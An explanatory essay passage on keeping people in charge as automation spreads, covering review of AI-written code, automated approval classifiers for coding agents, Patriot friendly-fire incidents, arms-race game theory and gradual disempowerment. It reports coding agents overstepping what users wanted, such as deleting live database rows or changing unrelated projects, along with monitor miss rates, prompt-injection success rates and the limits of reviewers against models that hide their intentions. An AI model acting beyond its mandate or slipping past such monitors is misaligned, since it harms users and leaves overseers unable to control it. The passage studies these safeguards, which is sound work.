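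By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. People still reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests. A few busy projects may therefore account for most of the gap, so it is weak evidence that developers in general merge AI-written code without reading it.

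Human review declined most clearly at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Among projects that were active throughout, human review fell less, to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so they cannot say how much of this code AI wrote.

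The number of human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may have been giving as much attention as before, spread over far more code. The median reviewer kept commenting on three pull requests a month, and if each person had written as many comments as before while submitting 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 36%. Even so, a person is less likely to examine any one line closely.

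These measurements have weaknesses. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end, so their comparison group must include some AI-written code. Their line counts also include files that programs generate and nobody would normally read. They treat the results as a warning sign and propose comprehension audits, in which developers have to explain their work to an independent examiner.

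Human review recovered in a different set of open-source projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

Whether that counts as a recovery depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that the review rate for agents' work is higher than the rate for human work if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and lower if they count as the author. A developer who approves a change they asked for is a weaker safeguard than a colleague who sees it fresh. Still, the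 trend is evidence that human review does not have to decline steadily as agents write more of the code.

### When the bottleneck stays where it is

A company can also leave the human step alone and accept a smaller gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. It measured coding activity by commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

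MIT Sloan summarises the result as up to 180% more coding activity, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the shortfall to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this far below 1 means that adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

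Suppose AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally in a standard production formula with that elasticity:

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. With AI effort at 2.8 and human effort doubled, output would reach about 2.3 times its original level. A company in this position therefore gains a great deal by hiring people or automating some of the human work, though it still produces slightly more software than before if it does neither.

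The human bottleneck in these figures may lie outside code review. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Most of the gap between code written and software released therefore arises before review. Developers may be discarding much of what the agents write, or putting far more of it into each pull request, which would leave reviewers with more to read than the number of pull requests suggests. After the merge, somebody still has to decide what to release and when. The app marketplaces point to another limit, because automating all these steps would not give customers more time to use the software.

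## Who approves an AI agent's commands

A coding agent also runs commands on the developer's computer, for example to install a package, delete a folder or send files to a server. Code review comes too late to prevent harm from these commands, because they take effect as soon as they run. Companies that make coding agents therefore added an approval step before commands run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to wait for its user's approval before running most commands or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic and two of its competitors gave most of these decisions to a second AI model.

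### Users who stopped reading the requests

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention when they are repeatedly asked the same kind of question.

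A high approval rate does not prove this, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users had approved whole classes of command in advance, with rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

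Some of these users still supervised the agent, but they had switched from approving each action to watching it and stepping in when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, but that experienced users also interrupted it more often.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast agent. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra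 privileges more carefully. People may overstate their care in a survey, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

### How the automated approver works

Anthropic introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as less risky than skipping all checks, but not risk-free. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in organisations with a special configuration for US medical-privacy law.

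Auto mode first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows most actions that only read files, as well as ordinary edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hostile instructions.

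The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check without any reasoning, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model examines the action again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in employees' normal work, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

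When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

In OpenAI's equivalent for its agent Codex, few decisions reach a person. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a command can change or connect to. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and a person had to decide the remaining three. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped 720 times to wait for a person. The sandbox handled far more actions than the reviewer did, using preset limits that require no judgement about individual actions.

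Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has made a similar system the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

### The test with planted commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

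The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to complete the table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

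Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue does not explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands early in a session.

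The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who stood to lose a month's work might read the commands more carefully. Even so, people would have to do about six and a half times as well on their own projects to match the classifier. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study could not show whether catching one makes people more alert to the next. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran the comparison.

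The classifier missed about nine of the 52 real cases from March, and with so few cases its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so a person had caught what the classifier might miss. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every command carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, run that spring with deliberately ambiguous requests. The classifier also missed some overreaching actions in that test.

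### What the rates mean for 10,000 commands

Suppose agents propose 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The rates in this table come from tests that used different commands and different versions of the classifier, so the table gives only a rough sense of scale.

| Approver | Test that supplied the rate | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average | Planted commands | 1.4 | 8.6 |
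| Person, after 50 requests | Planted commands | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier | Planted commands | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier | 52 real cases | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The classifier would also block about 40 harmless commands, at its measured rate of 0.4%. A person who refuses 3% of requests would refuse about 300, almost all of them harmless, although many of those refusals would be changes of mind rather than mistakes.

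The classifier's advantage shrinks if people run more commands because they no longer have to approve them. On these figures, a user who ran five to eight times as many commands in auto mode would let through as many dangerous ones as before. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions, and quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions running at once. Finished work increased much less. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests.

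Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker than the evidence from the planted commands. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, more of the work in manual sessions could cause serious harm, whoever approves the commands.

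Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without an approver, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. OpenAI's reviewer made more difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on one OpenAI model from 19% to 5.8%.

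The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated approval is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier allowed 11% of planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer guarantees nothing, and that nobody should rely on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

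### Could people do the job if it were better designed?

The software in the planted-command test gave people a poor way to review commands, so the results may not show that people cannot do this job. Most approval requests show only a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ranks among the least informative ways to present a decision. A short command can start a long script, and the request does not show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made the command's effect clear.

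Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan is in ordinary language and usually covers a whole task, and users are well placed to judge whether it is what they want. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. Plan mode is also optional, so the people who use it have chosen to review something. The contrast is good evidence that people will engage with an approval request, but not that they would have caught the planted commands.

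*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing the design. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant whose requests were all in plain language. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these overreaching actions. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which involved overreach, so they had more reason to pay attention. Some of the overreach was also mild enough that a sensible person might have welcomed it.

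Another of Yan's groups saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group was no stricter, and stopped 54% of the overreach. Showing people fewer requests may not be enough to make them more careful, at least when there were few to begin with.

Poorly designed requests probably explain much of the failure among testers who had not had time to tire. A direct test would show people the same dangerous commands as raw text and as plain descriptions of the consequences. But better requests would not solve the problem of volume. At ten seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take two hours, and the agent would have to stop for every one. This is a capacity gap, made worse by the interruption each hand-off causes. There is no response-time gap, because an agent can wait for an answer without anything breaking. Companies automated approval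 because waiting held up the work and users were already avoiding the approval step, but they could still keep people for the few decisions where a careful answer is worth the delay.

### What the person still controls

In auto mode, the user mainly approves the plan before the work starts and the result after it ends, but neither approval is guaranteed. Claude Code does not require a plan, and when it presents one, the first option in the approval menu is to accept it and continue in auto mode. After the work ends, Claude can now approve pull requests that a team's policy allows, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026).

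A person who approves the plan and reviews the pull request can control the goal, the general approach and what goes into the product, but has much less control over what the agent does in between. Rejecting a pull request keeps bad code out, but it does not restore a database the agent deleted or recall an email it sent. A plan also leaves many steps unspecified. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

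Users can keep some control over the middle of a task by setting limits beforehand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about half of respondents said they set such limits, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the engineering manager Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

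But people may be reluctant to set firm limits. Yan had a third group write rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them. This group stopped about 40% of the overreach, less than the people who had reviewed each action individually, but they felt just as much in control.

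Handing difficult cases back to a person is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In OpenAI's example, the user decides three actions out of 10,000. The automated reviewer has already rejected each of the three, and the user has not followed the others. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position when they had to take over a process they had stopped watching. To make a sound decision, the user would need a request that looked more like a plan than a command, stating what the agent was trying to achieve, what it had already done and, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, whether the action could be undone.

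## Military rivals and automated companies: the argument from competition

When the connected parts of a system belong to rivals or trading partners, usually nobody can slow them all down. A company can decide how long its own AI agents wait for approval, but not how quickly its competitors answer customers, and an army cannot control how fast the other side's missiles fly. Several writers conclude that autonomy will spread through armies and economies even if almost everyone involved would prefer that it did not.

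### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which involves steps too complex and fast for a person to direct each one. Crews switched to automatic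 mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

In 2003, a Patriot operator who saw the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile had "just seconds" to override the machine, according to CBS News. The crew that shot down a British Tornado on 23 March that year had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew launched, and both airmen died. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters and had not loaded the codes for a second method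 of identification.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A person approved this launch, so the failure was more like the testers approving planted commands than a human being too slow to take part.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. An officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or forgot, that lifting the standby while the batteries were in automatic mode would fire a missile. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor, which carries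 its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

These were two of the 11 times (18%) that US Patriot units fired during the invasion (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The other nine launches were at real ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If it had two million such chances and made one mistake per million, it would produce two false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost one alarm in five would then be wrong, even though the system was right 99.9999% of the time. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited this war badly.

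The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added oversight to the chain of command and included similar incidents in training, but did not lengthen the training much. Similar errors still occurred in tests, and the restrictions on firing were still in place in 2017. Hawley warns that when operated by a poorly trained crew, Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system".

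People therefore took a decision back from a fast machine during a war. The risk was tolerable because Iraq had fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Hawley accepts that a large salvo would overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot, and the same order could have led to many deaths against an enemy able to fire such a salvo. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, but New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported conflicting accounts of whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down, so the incident is weak evidence about automation.

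### From missile defence to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, has made the best-known argument that this kind of automation will spread. His *A Million Mistakes a Second* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018) describes a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions, an idea he attributes to Chinese military academics. In a "flash war", automated forces would react to one another and escalate the conflict before anybody could stop them, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010.

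The argument starts from the premise that machines already have to act alone in part of warfare. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that, since at least the 1980s, warships have had a mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself once somebody switches it on. This premise is secure, but the time available to respond varies. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so it arrives about a minute after a radar detects it 100 kilometres away, and about three minutes after detection at 300 kilometres. Better sensors can therefore give people more time to respond, though faster missiles would shorten it again.

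The next premise is that the faster side wins, even if it makes worse decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" whose "decisions are bad, but they're faster". The Center for Public Integrity's *Scary Fast* describes the doctrine behind this worry, which teaches officers to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting before the enemy can, so that the enemy is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

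Speed is only one military advantage, however. Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*, lists six contests that will shape future wars, including hiding versus finding and understanding versus confusion. A force that the enemy cannot find has less need to react quickly. Being slow can even help. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, wrote in 1973 that time "is the best healer of mistakes". A Pentagon official in the first Trump administration similarly praised bombers because they take longer to arrive than missiles, which gives leaders time to negotiate. The premise about speed is strongest where both sides can see each other and the first accurate shot decides the fight.

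Scharre's argument also depends on automation spreading from the defence of a ship to an entire front. He imagines thousands of drones on each side, coordinating their attacks while AI systems pick out moving targets. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in the action. He expects this to take several decades. At the time of the interview, people were still flying most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. A year later, activists said that drones able to choose and strike targets independently had been used to some extent but not widely deployed, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

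People can keep making the slower decisions in a war even when weapons act quickly. Grid dispatchers kept their jobs alongside relays that act in milliseconds, and a general could likewise decide where to attack and when to stop while machines did the aiming. The comparison fails if automated fighting changes the front faster than commanders can respond. But vehicles, fuel and ammunition still take time to move, which limits how fast the front can change. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to automate sooner, partly because it has no such limits.

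The final premise is that nobody could stop a flash war. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, but Scharre sees no good way to impose one on two armies. He is right about an outside referee, but each army can limit its own machines, for example by programming them never to cross a border without an order. A flash war also requires weapons that are allowed to strike back. If two systems can only shoot down what is flying at them, they stop firing when nothing is coming. The risk therefore depends heavily on what armies let their machines attack, as well as on how fast the machines are.

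### Why both sides might automate against their wishes

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to automate their weapons or keep people in charge of them. The table gives each country's score for each outcome, where a higher score is better.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A automates | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores higher by automating, whether B keeps people in charge (4 instead of 3) or automates too (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both automate and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

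Now suppose that automation can start a war by accident, and that such a war would lower each country's score by 10 points. The expected scores fall by 10 times the probability of war.

| Risk of war if one automates | Risk if both automate | Scores if one automates (automated side first) | Score for each if both automate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3.5 and 0.5 | 1 | Both automate |
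| 5% | 20% | 3.5 and 0.5 | 0 | One automates and the other does not |
| 15% | 20% | 2.5 and −0.5 | 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 15% | 30% | 2.5 and −0.5 | −1 | Neither automates |

Automating gains a country one point whatever its rival does, so it is worthwhile as long as the country's own decision raises the risk of war by less than 10 percentage points. In the first row, each decision raises the risk by only five percentage points, so both countries automate and end up with a score of 1, worse than in the original table. Two countries may therefore automate even when both recognise the danger.

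In the third row, neither country wants to automate first, but each would follow the other. A credible promise not to automate is then enough to keep both from doing so, because neither gains by breaking it. The outcome also depends heavily on what leaders believe about the risks. If the risks are actually those in the fourth row but generals on both sides believe they are those in the first, both countries will automate.

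Countries also face this choice repeatedly, which makes restraint easier. With the original scores, if each country would respond to a breach by automating permanently, a country that breaks the agreement gains a point a year until its rival notices, and then loses a point every year. If the rival notices after one year, each country does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values next year at least half as much as this year. If the breach stays hidden for five years, it must value next year at least 87% as much. Such breaches could be hard to detect, because a drone that waits for its pilot's approval may differ only in software from one that does not.

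The table also assumes tight coupling, because A's score drops to 1 only if B's speed can seriously harm a force run by people. Suppose both countries have submarines that can stay hidden and retaliate a day later. Automating alone might then be worth 2.9 instead of 4, and being the only one not to automate might be worth 2.5 instead of 1. Neither country would have a reason to automate, whatever the other did.

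### What governments have agreed

Nuclear weapons are the closest real case to the submarine one, and the United States and China have reached some agreement on them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could say so with little military disadvantage, since each has forces meant to survive a first strike. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. Scharre wants Russia, Britain and France to join, and wants human control defined more clearly.

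The statement also covers only the final decision, and the leader making it may rely on automatic warnings. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He had much more knowledge from outside the system to draw on than the isolated Patriot crew did. In the same decade, the Soviet Union built a program to estimate the likelihood of a surprise attack, but KGB officers fed it worthless reports because their superiors rewarded them for sending information.

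Talks on conventional weapons have moved slowly. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries then proposed negotiating rules. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can prevent an agreement.

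Support for international action is much wider than that result suggests, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates. But a treaty without the leading military powers would barely change the incentives in the payoff table for the countries best able to automate. Scharre thinks a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people rather than tanks or ships, has a better chance because armies would give up less.

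Senior officers in the United States often say that a person should stay in the loop, but Scharre notes that this is not official policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved some rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

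Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to make an Autonomous Warfare Command the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is good evidence that the United States wants more autonomous weapons soon. It is weaker evidence that people will no longer decide whether to fire, because the command could operate weapons that wait for human approval.

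### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economic version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In Critch's story, companies adopt software that manages staff so well that it gradually replaces managers, up to the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than others, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing eventually form a "production web" that can operate without human-run suppliers. At first it sells people cheap goods. But boards and regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and the web ends up using resources that people need to survive.

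Critch's main point is that the outcome does not depend on any particular company, because if one refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Coupling extends this pressure to suppliers. An automated company must lose something by waiting for a slow supplier, which gives it a reason to choose a faster one.

Suppose each day of delay costs a manufacturer $2,000. If a supplier run by people takes three days to confirm an order and an automated one takes minutes, the human-run supplier has to charge $6,000 less to win the order. But if another part for the same product takes ten days to arrive, the three-day wait costs nothing and the manufacturer can choose the cheaper supplier. The manufacturer could also avoid the delay by keeping spare parts in stock. Automation therefore spreads from buyer to supplier only where the supplier's response holds up the whole job and storage is expensive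 or impossible.

The New York Stock Exchange came under similar pressure, and it automated ordinary trading but kept people running some of its auctions. A human-run supplier could likewise use software to answer customers at once while people still decide what the factory makes. Pressure from automated customers would then lead the company to automate customer service first, and it might never automate its management.

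The later part of Critch's story does not follow from coupling alone, because a chain of automated companies could still serve its human customers and obey its human owners. It would stop doing so only if the companies' software pursued goals that differ from what those people want, and owners, courts and governments failed to correct it. Speed makes that failure more likely, since a board that meets every three months cannot follow thousands of deals a day. But a board can forbid whole classes of deals in advance, and a government can require records that its own software can search.

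### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the broader argument that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and laws and partly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of that work, institutions can neglect people without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

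This argument relies on the same economic competition as Critch's story, in which companies and states that keep people in slower or more expensive roles fall behind those that do not. It also depends on coupling between the economy, the state and culture, because people who lose influence in one area may be less able to use another to regain it. For example, voters could respond to falling wages by taxing automated companies. But if those companies pay most of the taxes and AI produces most of the news, the government has less reason to listen to voters, who may also find it harder to see what is happening.

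None of these links requires a quick response. Elections and tax laws take years, and so would most of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People should therefore have many opportunities to act, and a response-time gap cannot explain why they would lose control. The danger is that they let those opportunities pass while each step still looks profitable or harmless, and have less power by the time they object.

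Automating some of a worker's tasks can make the rest more valuable, but this only delays the problem until machines are good enough at everything. A stronger objection is that people can keep influence without being needed as workers, as pensioners do by voting and shareholders do by owning companies. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, whereas the governments of several other oil states have used the income to avoid answering to their citizens. Norway had democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which suggests that it matters what rights people secure while institutions still depend on them.

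### Who sets the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how quickly any of this could happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Running a company or a war consists largely of open-ended tasks, so this gap is relevant to both Critch's argument and Scharre's.

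The record in software and finance gives them some support. AI agents raised coding activity far more than releases of finished software, and the New York Stock Exchange took thirty years to go from electronic delivery of orders to automatic execution of most trades. Scharre similarly argues that working out how to use a new weapon has mattered more to armies than having it first. Scharre says that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real contest with China is over which country's organisations can adopt it.

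Critch could reply that slow organisations do not have to change if new ones replace them. A company that starts out automated has no managers to retrain or procedures to rewrite. This is the best answer to Kapoor and colleagues, and it should apply most to businesses that are cheap to start, such as software companies. But even a new company has to get permits, bank accounts and customers from organisations that still work at human speed. The argument applies much less to electricity networks, hospitals and armies, which newcomers cannot easily replace. War can force an army to change much faster than in peacetime, though, so its slow pace now is weak evidence about a future conflict.

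Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model offers some evidence on whether a competitor can slow down alone. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

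Anthropic chose a delay while competing with several other leading laboratories, which is evidence against the strongest claim, that competition leaves a company no choice. How much the delay will hurt Anthropic is still unknown. If customers and researchers stay, the penalty for going slower alone is smaller than the penalty in the payoff table. Six weeks may be too short to test this, since a company can accept a brief delay even if it could not sustain one for a year.

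Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have given the rest of the world very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but a small effect is plausible when rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. Anthropic can still use the six weeks to make its next model safer, whatever its rivals do. The other leading laboratories would probably also have to slow down to delay dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks.

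## Laws and designs meant to keep people in charge

A company that slows down alone can lose business to its rivals, but a law can bind every company. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

### What Article 14 requires

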